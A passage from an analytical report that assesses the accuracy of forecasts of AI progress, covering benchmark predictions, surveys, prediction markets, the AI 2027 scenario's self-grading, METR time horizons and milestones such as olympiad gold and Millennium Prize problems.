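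Over the 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat either of two rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". The group's median forecast did much better than its typical member's, with weak evidence that it beat "no change" and none that it beat "the trend continues". The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which favors both rules.

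We can learn little about benchmarks from those overall results. "No change" would have been a terrible forecast for MATH in 2024, and a straight line through Minerva's score, rising 2.9 points a month, would have passed 100% in December 2023. A trend rule for a benchmark must flatten as the score nears its maximum, and choosing how it flattens requires a judgment about future progress.

### Comparing different questions

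Forecasters on Metaculus have answered far more AI questions than these contests contain. In a 2023 review by Metaculus, the community's median forecast had a Brier score of 0.207 on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI. A version that gives more weight to forecasters with good records scored 0.182. On 88 questions about quantities, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the community's CRPS was 0.096, while spreading the probability evenly over the permitted range would have scored 0.172.

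Forecasters on Metaculus therefore knew something about AI. But their forecasts were compared with a 50% answer and an even spread of probability, which are both much easier to beat than a forecast based on a trend. The scores are also averaged from each question's first forecast to its closing date, so they can't show whether accuracy improved over that time.

Open Philanthropy (2023) published an analysis of whether forecast accuracy depended on lead time. It used a tournament of 111 AI questions that the foundation had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, with lead times from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers. The analysis compared the log score of the forecast when each question closed with the time left until the answer. It found no relationship, either overall or after allowing for the type of question.

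Metaculus reverses the log score so that higher is better, and a forecast that spreads probability evenly scores zero. The tournament's forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all of the site's questions about quantities, and about 70% of the tournament's forecasts scored above zero. Many of the tournament's questions were evidently hard at any lead time, or attracted less careful forecasting despite the prize money.

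Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. These errors cancelled out, so the forecasts looked unbiased overall. Some of the questions were only weakly related to AI ability, according to the analysis itself. Several were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Counts of new papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines as much as on the growth of the field.

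The flat relationship with lead time is much weaker evidence than it sounds. The 95% interval for the slope runs from −0.002 to +0.002, almost certainly per day, since 69 scores this scattered couldn't determine a yearly slope so precisely. A slope of 0.002 per day adds up to 0.73 over a year, slightly more than the average score. The data are therefore compatible with an extra year of lead time either eliminating the forecasters' advantage over an even spread or doubling it. The comparison was also mostly between lead times of under a year and about two years, because the more distant questions had no answers yet.

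Forecast errors could be larger for more distant dates even if log scores were the same. The log score compares a forecast with an even spread over the range that the question writer allowed, and question writers naturally allow wider ranges for more distant dates. Suppose a question about next year allows scores from 40% to 60%, and forecasters spread their belief evenly over 5 of the 20 percentage points. A question about a date three years away allows 40% to 100%, and they spread their belief evenly over 15 of the 60. If both results fall within the forecast ranges, the two forecasts get the same log score, although the second range is three times as wide and its typical error is three times as large.

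Differences between questions can also hide the effect of lead time, as they did in the PredictionBook data. An earlier Metaculus series, from late 2019 and early 2020, averaged 1.77 on its 11 settled questions about quantities, two and a half times the score of the later tournament. Its forecasters were a mix of the site's best and AI safety experts, and they answered different questions. That gap is larger than most plausible effects of an extra year of lead time. Scoring the forecasts on each tournament question at several dates before it closed could give a better answer, because the permitted range and the result would be the same at every lead time.

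## How accurate are AI forecasts made a year or less ahead?

Forecasts of benchmark scores made about a year ahead were fairly good in 2025, and forecasters who gave ranges made them about the right width. The same forecasters expected AI companies to earn roughly half of what they did. In 2026, several careful forecasts of AI progress looked too low within weeks or months. Measured in time, the forecasts were off by about a week to about seven months. Forecasts made a few months closer to the target date weren't clearly more accurate, except at the very end, when most of the models that would set the final record scores were already public.

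### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website of AI explainers, invited its followers to make forecasts about AI in 2025, and 421 people responded between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) lists the questions, and Epoch AI analysed the results after the year ended.

Forecasters predicted the best scores that AI would reach by 31 December 2025 on FrontierMath and four other benchmarks. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a strong reference solution gets 1. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from real software projects, Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking contests, and OSWorld has several hundred simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. Forecasters also predicted the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic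 and xAI, calculated as December's revenue times twelve.

| Question | Starting value in the survey | Median forecast | Result | When the forecast value was due at the actual pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 3 weeks early |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 3 months late |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 5 months early |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 3 months early |
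| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1 week early |
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 5 months early |

The figures in the last column are rough conversions. They are calculated as if each score rose steadily through the year and revenue grew at a constant percentage rate, but real records move in jumps.

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast missed by 10 points on average, while a forecast of "no change" would have missed by 40. That is a skill of 75%, close to the 72% that Hypermind's crowd had on MATH eleven months ahead. The 75% slightly overstates the forecasters' skill, because OpenAI announced its o3 model about three weeks into the survey. If the "no change" forecast starts from the scores OpenAI reported for o3, its average error falls to 30 points and the forecasters' skill falls to 67%.

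The survey's pooled FrontierMath forecast of 40% looks almost perfect because the median forecast was too low before o3 was announced and too high afterward. Epoch AI puts the earlier median about 30 points below the eventual result and the later one about 10 points above it. o3 raised the record from 2% to 24%, and Binksmith and colleagues point out that this already exceeded the earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard made their forecasts before the announcement and 275 after.

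News cut the forecasters' error by two-thirds within a few weeks, though their new forecasts were slightly too high. This was partly excusable, because the 24% came from OpenAI's own tests, while Epoch AI's tests, which decided the question, gave o3 no more than 18.7%. Epoch AI's analyst also forecast too high in May 2025, expecting the score to clearly exceed 50% by December.

SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the crowd's forecast, 88%, was too high. The many models Epoch AI has run on the benchmark have together solved only 87% of its problems, so to reach 88%, one model would have had to solve slightly more than all of them combined. Respondents argued, reasonably, that developers train their models specifically for this test and that scores rise quickly once they pass the middle of the range.

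Some of the results are also uncertain. The RE-Bench figure comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and nobody had tested two other strong models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. For OSWorld, Epoch AI corrected its initial result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which raised the forecasters' error from 6 points to nearly 13. The benchmark's maintainers had also changed most of its tasks in July. An error of a few points on a question like this may come as much from the measurement as from the forecast.

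### Getting the starting point wrong

The two worst misses, on Cybench and revenue, began with out-of-date figures in the survey. The organisers told respondents that the Cybench record was 35%, not knowing that a US government institute had already tested OpenAI's o1 and got 45%. The median forecast was 62%, which implied a gain of 27 points. The same gain from 45% would have given a forecast of 72%, which would have been 10 points too low instead of 20.

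Other respondents gave reasons unrelated to the baseline. Some judged the tasks to be hard without looking at the trend. Others expected companies to keep quiet about high scores on a hacking test because such scores would attract scrutiny.

The survey's revenue baseline of $4.7 billion included an outdated figure for OpenAI, from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the three companies' revenue was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast was 3.4 times the baseline, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. Revenue grew 4.8 times instead, so in proportional terms the outdated baseline accounts for about half of the error and the underestimated growth accounts for the rest.

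A second possible explanation is that people confused December's annual rate with the total for the year, which would be much lower. Epoch AI found that nine of the 33 written explanations clearly referred to the annual rate, two clearly referred to the total, and the other 22 were vague. Some people may therefore have been confused, but anyone who multiplied the survey's own baseline would have reached the same answer either way.

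The forecasters didn't underestimate everything outside the laboratory. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and the figure was about 0.6%. (Their record on OpenAI's official risk levels was mixed.)

### Did the ranges contain the results?

Respondents could add an 80% range to each forecast, and roughly a third of them did.

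| Question | Ranges given | Share containing the result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Revenue | 111 | 57.7% |
| Public concern | 111 | 73.0% |

Pooling the five benchmarks gives 81%, which is nearly perfect calibration. That is much better than in Hypermind's 2021 contest, where the results on both language benchmarks fell outside the crowd's 90% range. The ranges for revenue were clearly too narrow or too low.

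The 684 benchmark ranges are forecasts of only five results, and one strong model can move all five. If two more benchmarks had produced surprises as large as Cybench's, the pooled figure would probably have been in the seventies, even with equally careful forecasting. The OSWorld share may also be too high, because Epoch AI's detailed notes on that question still use the uncorrected result. People who give a range may also be more careful than those who don't.

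### AI 2027's predictions for 2025

Half of the survey's respondents expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030, which is early by most standards. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a small group called the AI Futures Project, forecasts even faster progress. It describes AI automating AI research and leading to superintelligence in 2027, and it gives numbers for many of the steps.

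In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compares how far each measure moved with how far its own scenario had predicted, and concludes that progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, with a median of 84%, because seven of them concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The group prefers the category average, which gives computing power less weight, because it thinks the main uncertainty is what a given amount of computing power will achieve, and this seems right.

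The scenario was least accurate on SWE-bench Verified. It predicted that the score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached 74.5%, and the record was still 80.9% at the end of December. This prediction, made a few months ahead, was therefore more than six months too early. It also missed by more percentage points than the forecast for December that the AI Digest crowd had made about a year ahead.

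The scenario was closer on company finances. It projected $18 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI, and the actual figure was about $20 billion, which made it much more accurate than the survey respondents' forecasts. It also projected valuations of $500 billion for leading AI companies in June, and OpenAI reached that valuation by October.

Two of the grades depend on which version of the forecast, or which estimate of the present, is used. METR's 80% task time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the forecasters' model, but at 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph they published in April 2025, which contained an error. The forecasters have also lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 is now about what they originally believed was true at the start of the scenario, so the revision offsets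 most of a year's predicted progress.

The AI Futures Project judged most of its own qualitative predictions in AI 2027 to be on pace. Such predictions are easier to satisfy than numerical ones, because a description like "impressive in theory, unreliable in practice" fits many products in many years. One of the checkable details was wrong. AI 2027 put its leading company three to nine months ahead of rivals, but the AI Futures Project now thinks the real lead was two months at most.

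The same forecasters then erred in the opposite direction. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that AI coding agents had improved faster than the forecasters expected over the previous three to five months.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reports having overestimated nearly every benchmark in 2025 except FrontierMath, and having underestimated revenue, which was $30.5 billion rather than the $17 billion forecast. On 14 January 2026, Cotra published new forecasts for the end of that year.

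| Measure | Value in January | Median for December 2026 | 20th–80th percentile | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% task time horizon | 4 h 49 min | 24 hours | 15–40 hours | About a working week, on METR's new tasks |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | – | 174 |
| Revenue of the three companies, annualised | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $60–300 billion | Depends on December |
| Share of Americans naming technology as the top problem | 1% | 2% | 1–7% | Depends on December |
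| Optimists about AI minus pessimists | +4.4 points | +4 points | −10 to +8 points | Depends on a poll near year-end |

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks (37 in January) into one score. It had been rising by 15.5 points a year, and Cotra's forecast of 169 assumed almost exactly that rate. Epoch AI reported in its newsletter of 11 November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, above the previous record of 169 held by GPT-6 Astra. The index had risen 20 points in ten months. At the earlier rate, it would have reached 174 around the end of April 2027, so the forecast was five to six months too slow.

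Before Claude Fable 5.2 appeared, Cotra's forecast was exactly right about the index but badly wrong about FrontierMath, one of its component benchmarks. Cotra estimated that an index score of 169 corresponded to about 85% on FrontierMath's three easier tiers, and guessed 80% because progress usually slows near the top. GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on the index and 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. Averages over many benchmarks are easier to forecast than any single benchmark because the surprises partly cancel, but someone who wants to know when AI will be able to do a particular thing needs a forecast for the specific benchmark.

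A high index score doesn't establish what a model can do at work, either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

Cotra's time horizon forecast looked too low after five weeks, when METR published its estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In March, on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra raised the guess to more than 100 hours. Cotra acknowledged that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was very noisy, but the model had also solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that would take a person more than eight hours, each at least once. Cotra also suggested that very long tasks may break into shorter ones that several AI agents can share, in which case the time horizon could start growing much faster.

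The current horizon is harder to determine. Almost all of Cotra's range lies above 16 hours, the point at which METR's old tasks stop giving reliable results. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit, though the results were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues put the leading models at about a working week, according to Faisal's report.

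If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, Cotra's January median was too low by 0.7 doublings, with the result at the 80th percentile, and the March guess was too high by at least 1.3 doublings. This is only suggestive, because the new tasks differ from the old ones and mostly have estimated human times, and December isn't over. But it would repeat what happened with FrontierMath after o3, when a startling result moved the forecast in the right direction but too far. This time the overshoot would be larger than the original error.

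### Ten tasks for 2026

Cotra also estimated the chance that AI would be able to do each of ten tasks by the end of 2026. In each of five subjects, Cotra gave one task about an 80% chance and a harder one about 20%. Planned Obsolescence (2026) includes Cotra's assessment of all ten as of 13 August.

| Subject | Task given 80% | Status | Task given 20% | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game play | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
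| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make ten hours of excellent text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

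The olympiad result was the clearest, as several AI systems got full marks in July. The journal paper was less clear. By then, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs, but several people told Cotra they doubted the agents could explain the work well enough to write the paper. Cotra had mainly been thinking of the mathematics, which is no longer in doubt.

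Cotra's probabilities implied that five of the ten tasks would be done by the end of December. By mid-August, 60% of the way through the forecast period, four were done on a generous count. A steady pace would have produced three, so tasks were completed about a third faster than predicted, which agrees with Cotra's own estimate of 30% to 50% faster. With only ten tasks, though, one fewer completed would have matched the forecast, and one more would have made the pace about two-thirds faster than predicted.

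The Brier score is just as uncertain. Counting only those four as done gives 0.22. If the birthday party and the video also happen before the deadline, the score improves to 0.10. A perfectly calibrated forecaster using these probabilities would average 0.16, so those two events could decide whether the final score is better or worse than that average.

Cotra scored the tasks with a lot of help from two AI models, which disagreed about how to score the party. Cotra also warns that the tasks on the list are easy to specify, and that such tasks tend to be easier for AI. Being early on this list therefore needn't mean being early on the four extreme outcomes in the same post, which range from nearly full automation of AI research (10%) to an unrecoverable loss of control (0.5%). One year can hardly test probabilities this low. If AI research isn't almost fully automated by the deadline, a forecaster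 who said 10% gets a Brier score of 0.01 and one who said 1% gets 0.0001, both close to the perfect score of 0.

### People against the trend line

The expert panel's forecast of METR's 80% time horizon looked too low even sooner than Cotra's. Forecasting Research reports that METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview three days before the survey closed. That was already above the public's median forecast of 3 hours for December. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, which models would reach in less than three more weeks at their pace since 2023. The experts' forecast, made about eight months ahead, was therefore too slow by roughly seven months.

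The experts' median forecast looks like an extrapolation of METR's long-run trend, or slightly below it. Going from 1.5 hours, the record when the survey opened, to 3.4 hours by the end of the year means doubling every 216 days. The table compares that forecast and Cotra's with extrapolations from the three doubling times METR published in January.

| Doubling time | 50% horizon in December 2026, from 4 h 49 min a year earlier | 80% horizon in December 2026, from 1.5 hours in April |
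|---|---|---|
| 196 days (fitted to 2019–2025) | 18 hours | 3.7 hours |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 35 hours | 5.8 hours |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 91 hours | 10.9 hours |
| Forecasters' median | 24 hours (Cotra) | 3.4 hours (experts) |

If the 50% horizon is now about 40 hours, the trend since 2023 was the most accurate, and the long-run trend and the trend since 2024 were each off by a little over one doubling, in opposite directions. Cotra's upward adjustment to the long-run trend removed about a third of its error, so judgement helped in this case. The experts forecast a shorter horizon than even the slowest of the three trends.

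Traders on Manifold made a better forecast than the experts. Early in 2026, in the market *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, they gave a 70% chance to a doubling time under four and a half months and an 11% chance to one over six months. The experts' median implies a doubling time of about seven months. Faisal reports 3.6 months for recent models, which is close to the middle of the traders' distribution.

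No one could have known in advance which line to extend, because the slow one had just had a good year. Take o3's horizon of around 110 minutes, reported by Kwa and colleagues, and double it every seven months from April 2025. The result for the end of December is 4 hours 15 minutes, and the actual record was 4 hours 49. That is an error of less than a fifth of a doubling, or a little over a month. A doubling time of four months would have given 8 hours. (The test is kind to the slow trend because it begins with o3. Horizons doubled in about 135 days over 2025 as a whole, so starting from an earlier model would have led to a larger miss.)

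In early 2026, analysts looking at the same record disagreed about whether growth had accelerated. METR said growth in 2025 was consistent with the historical trend. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration on several measures, beginning around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warned that it might be confined to areas such as programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. A LessWrong post, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, estimated that growth had risen from about threefold a year before 2024 to tenfold, and predicted that it would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Tenfold growth from December 2025 would mean a horizon of about 50 hours now.

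Long extrapolations that predicted faster progress have been less accurate. In the *AI 2027* model's central path for a scenario that stays on schedule, the 80% time horizon reaches three working weeks, or about 120 hours, by the end of 2026. To get there from METR's May figure, the horizon would have to double every 45 days. Naam adds that the scenario's horizons are more than 100 times those he derives from work inside OpenAI and Google. A forecast could match METR's chart perfectly and still be far off about what AI does for a working engineer.

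### Are errors smaller at shorter lead times?

The forecasts of benchmark scores in this section and the last one were made from days to almost four years ahead. The table again uses the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. It shows how many times too high or too low the forecast ratio was, so a perfect forecast would have a value of 1.

| Lead time | Forecasts | Factor of error |
|---|---|---|
| Last forecast before the date | Metaculus: MMLU 2023, MATH 2025, MATH 2023 | 1.02, 1.05, 1.4 |
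| A few months | *AI 2027*: SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 1.9 |
| 9 to 11 months | Hypermind: MATH 2023, MMLU 2022, MMLU 2023, MATH 2022 | 1.3, 1.6, 2.4, 7 |
| 11 to 13 months | AI Digest: FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld, Cybench | 1.03, 1.7, 1.8, 2.8 |
| 21 to 23 months | Hypermind: MATH 2023 | 9 |
| About 3 years | Metaculus: MATH 2025 | 2.5 or more |
| Nearly 4 years | Hypermind: MATH 2025 | 17 or more |

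Errors shrink from the bottom of this table to the top. The typical error is a factor of about 1.75 for the eight forecasts made around a year ahead, and nearly 1, or almost no error, for the last forecasts before the date. But most of the evidence at long lead times comes from one surprise on one benchmark, because both of Hypermind's large long-range errors include Minerva's jump on MATH. Without those two, only one forecast made more than a year ahead remains, and its error is smaller than Cybench's.

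Forecasts made a few months ahead show little sign of being more accurate than those made a year ahead. *AI 2027*'s forecast for SWE-bench Verified is only one case, but the revisions in 2026 also suggest this. The experts' forecast of the 80% horizon was made about eight months ahead and was off by seven months. Cotra's forecast of the index was made nearly a year ahead and was off by five or six months. In both cases, one or two model releases caused the error. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR's estimate of its horizon was two and a half times as long. When progress comes in steps like that, a forecast for six months ahead has to allow for several of them, and their size matters more than the exact number of days left.

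These comparisons are between different questions and different people, so they have all the problems described for PredictionBook. None of the groups in this section publicly re-forecast a full set of questions every month or two. The AI Digest survey comes closest, since its responses can be split into those given before and after o3, but different people answered in each period.

### Which way do the errors lean?

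Seven of the eight year-ahead benchmark forecasts in the table were too low, two of them only slightly. Both crowds' revenue and ability forecasts were also mostly too low, as were Cotra's and the expert panel's in 2026. Someone who looked only at these results would raise every AI forecast a little.

That correction would have made forecasts less accurate for the people who already expected the fastest progress. In 2025, Cotra's forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark, and those in *AI 2027* were too high overall. Staff at the AI Futures Project ranked well in the AI Digest survey (one came 10th), but the three who shared their results each did worst on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench, where they expected too much progress. Across the whole survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmarks than people who expected them later, but chance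 could easily explain the difference.

The error in one year's forecast does little to predict the error in the next. When the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*, it calculated that if progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Months later, it reported that coding agents were improving faster than it had expected, and one of its forecasters cut from three years to one the 80% time horizon he thought necessary for automating coding.

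## Did forecasts of arrival dates narrow before the milestone arrived?

Forecasts mostly did not narrow in the few cases where enough people published them along the way. AI has reached three milestones that people had forecast for years: beating the best Go players, winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and solving a Millennium Prize problem. A week before the olympiad gold, traders were less sure of the outcome than they had been that winter. Three months before AI solved a Millennium problem, the median forecast on one Metaculus question about it was for a date more than nine years away. Other milestones came later than researchers expected, so forecasts have erred in both directions.

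### Go

In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at the board game Go. In May 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed ten years in an interview with *Wired*. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) also estimated about a decade, assuming programs kept improving by roughly one dan (a grade of playing strength) a year. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016.

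Hut's guess was 81 years too long and Coulom's about eight, so in years the error shrank a lot. In proportion it didn't shrink at all, since each guess was about five and a half times the true wait. (People remember these guesses because they were so wrong, and other forecasters may well have done better.)

Forecasts improved little in the last weeks before the match either. In January 2016 DeepMind revealed that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion 5–0 and won 494 of 495 games against other programs. Lee Sedol still predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1, and he lost 4–1.

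### Olympiad gold

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for high-school students that awards gold to roughly the top 8%. In February 2022 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, recorded a disagreement about whether an AI would win gold by 2025. Christiano gave it an 8% chance in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Later that year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the chance at 2.3% and experts put it at 8.6%. Traders on the prediction market Manifold thought gold was much more likely. One trader reported betting the price down from 58% to 40% and complained that the money would be stuck there for years. Tying up money for that long is one reason to distrust market prices at long lead times.

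Christiano also proposed how much the result should count. Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability Christiano had, so a gold would earn Yudkowsky log₂(0.16/0.08), or one bit of credit. Otherwise, Christiano would earn log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit.

Christiano's 8% was already a large revision. He first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach, then changed his mind within a week. He did so because he had looked up past problems and medal cutoffs and learned where the threshold was, not because AI had progressed.

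The cutoff for a gold medal also changes from year to year. In July 2024 a system from Google DeepMind (2024) scored 28 points, one short of that year's cutoff. According to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, four complete solutions (28 points) were enough for gold in three of the ten years before the 2025 contest. If the 2024 cutoff had been one point lower, the press could have reported the milestone a year earlier, although DeepMind's system took days on some problems and would have exceeded Christiano's time limit.

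After that near miss, the price on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* rose to about 69%, and by early 2025 it had reached 82% to 85%. It was down to 45% by about 12 July 2025, a few days before the contest, and fell to around 26% when no company announced an attempt. On 19 July, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, exactly the cutoff for gold, and the price rose to 93%. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later.

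The traders' uncertainty, measured by p(1 − p), nearly doubled during the last five months, from 0.13 when the price was 85% to just under the maximum of 0.25 when it was 45%. The total movement was also large. The price went from 40% to 85%, back to 45% and then to 100%, which gives squared revisions of 0.20, 0.16 and 0.30. These sum to about 0.67, while a Bayesian starting at 40% should average 0.24. One question can exceed its average through bad luck, and the final step was mostly bad luck. But the moves from 40% to 85% and back to 45% account for more than half of the total, and they look like the excess movement that Augenblick and Rabin found among volunteers.

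Traders lost confidence so late because they could see only public models. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) notes that one of the newest, Grok 4, got 11.9% on the same problems. The models that won gold were unreleased, and OpenAI said it would not release anything that good at mathematics for several months. By 12 July both companies probably already had systems that could win gold days later, so the traders' doubt was largely about what existing systems could do. Waiting reduces that kind of doubt only if somebody outside the company can test the model.

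Epoch AI's analyst predicted the medal better than the way AI would win it. Just before the contest, he gave AlphaProof, DeepMind's specialised proof system, a 70% chance of gold if DeepMind released its results. He gave a 60% chance that a general-purpose language model would solve three problems, enough for bronze or silver, but only a 5% chance that one would solve problem 3 or 6, usually the two hardest, or find a really creative solution. Within days, two language models had solved problem 3, an outcome that his forecast, read literally, had given a 5% chance. He argues in Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the five solved problems turned out to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that only the sixth was truly hard.

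One of Christiano's 2022 forecasts looks better now. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any olympiad up to 2025, under a rule for picking that problem in advance. The hardest problem under this rule was problem 3 in 2024, which DeepMind's system failed to solve, and problem 6 in 2025, which both companies' models failed to solve. AI systems first got full marks in July 2026, a year after the deadline. An assessment that counts his 8% forecast as a failure should also include the 4% forecast.

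In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt asked his PhD student Alexander Wei, who later led OpenAI's gold-medal work, to forecast the highest score on the MATH benchmark as of July 2025. Wei predicted 30% and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

### One medal, several answers

Olympiad forecasts also differ because the questions differ. Christiano wrote that he would have said 10% instead of 8% if companies could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year, and far more if any past olympiad had counted.

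The Polymarket question *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* would resolve to yes only if one of two outside competitions, the IMO Grand Challenge or the AI Mathematical Olympiad prize, showed that an AI had won. Neither OpenAI nor Google had entered those competitions. The last trades priced "yes" at a tenth of a cent on the dollar, months after two companies had reached the gold standard. That price and Manifold's 93% were both sensible because traders were forecasting different events.

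In October 2024, the crowd's median forecast for Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* was July 2026, with quartiles of March 2025 and October 2028. Two months later, fifteen people forecasting another Metaculus question, *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?*, had a median of November 2025, with quartiles of June 2025 and August 2026. The first interquartile range is about three times as wide as the second, but the first question also involves uncertainty about how far open-source models lag behind the best ones.

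By about November 2025 the range for open-source gold had narrowed from 43 months to 32, but its lower quartile was 15 July 2025, four months earlier. The crowd had therefore placed at least a quarter of its probability on dates that had already passed with no recorded event, presumably because some forecasters had not updated their forecasts. A Metaculus question about a similar contest in programming, qumeric's *AI wins IOI gold medal* (2022), resolved on 3 February 2025, a few weeks before the crowd's lower quartile for that question.

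### A Millennium Prize problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven famous problems. By 2025 people had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. In August and September of that year, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel for the chance that AI would solve another or substantially help to solve it. The median expert gave about 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and superforecasters gave almost the same figure for 2030. Experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter giving 81% or more and another quarter giving 30% or less.

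The medians imply a yearly chance of 4% to 5% until 2030 and about 7% in the 2030s, provided the milestone has not already arrived. The actual wait was one year. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

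In about November 2025, forecasters on Metaculus had expected a much longer wait. Their forecasts are listed beside isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), along with the crowd's answer to that question.

| Question | Forecast in November 2025 | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI solve the next Millennium problem? | 38% | 230 |
| When will anyone solve the next one? | September 2031 (quartiles October 2028 and February 2036) | 61 |
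| When will an AI, working independently, solve one and publish it in a journal? | June 2035 (quartiles before 2030 and March 2044) | 20 |
| When will someone prove or disprove the Riemann hypothesis? | December 2059 | 21 |

With one year left, the median forecast for the Riemann hypothesis was 33 years too late. The crowd's range for the first solution to any of the problems was more than seven years wide, but the solution came two years before the lower quartile.

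In the roughly seven months to June 2026, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) moved six months later, to December 2035. The wait shortened by only one month, from nine years and seven months to nine years and six months. The upper quartile moved seventeen months later. Forecasts that assume a constant hazard behave like this, because the expected wait stays the same as time passes. If the crowd's 26.5% chance of arrival before 2030 is spread evenly over the remaining time, the chance of arrival within three months is about 2%. There were only 17 forecasters, and they may not have been paying attention, so these forecasts are weak evidence of what well-informed people thought in June.

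Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at the start of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems, and press coverage later suggested he meant Navier–Stokes. His estimate was off by about two months, though a rival solved one first. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says this remark influenced his forecast most. He gave a 40% chance by 2030, twice the panel's median, and adds that some panelists may never have seen the remark.

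Simply believing the heads of AI companies would not have been a reliable way to forecast. In December 2024 Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025, and it didn't. Mayland put much of his effort into deciding which executive to trust, which he had to do before knowing who would be right.

### Proofs that don't count yet

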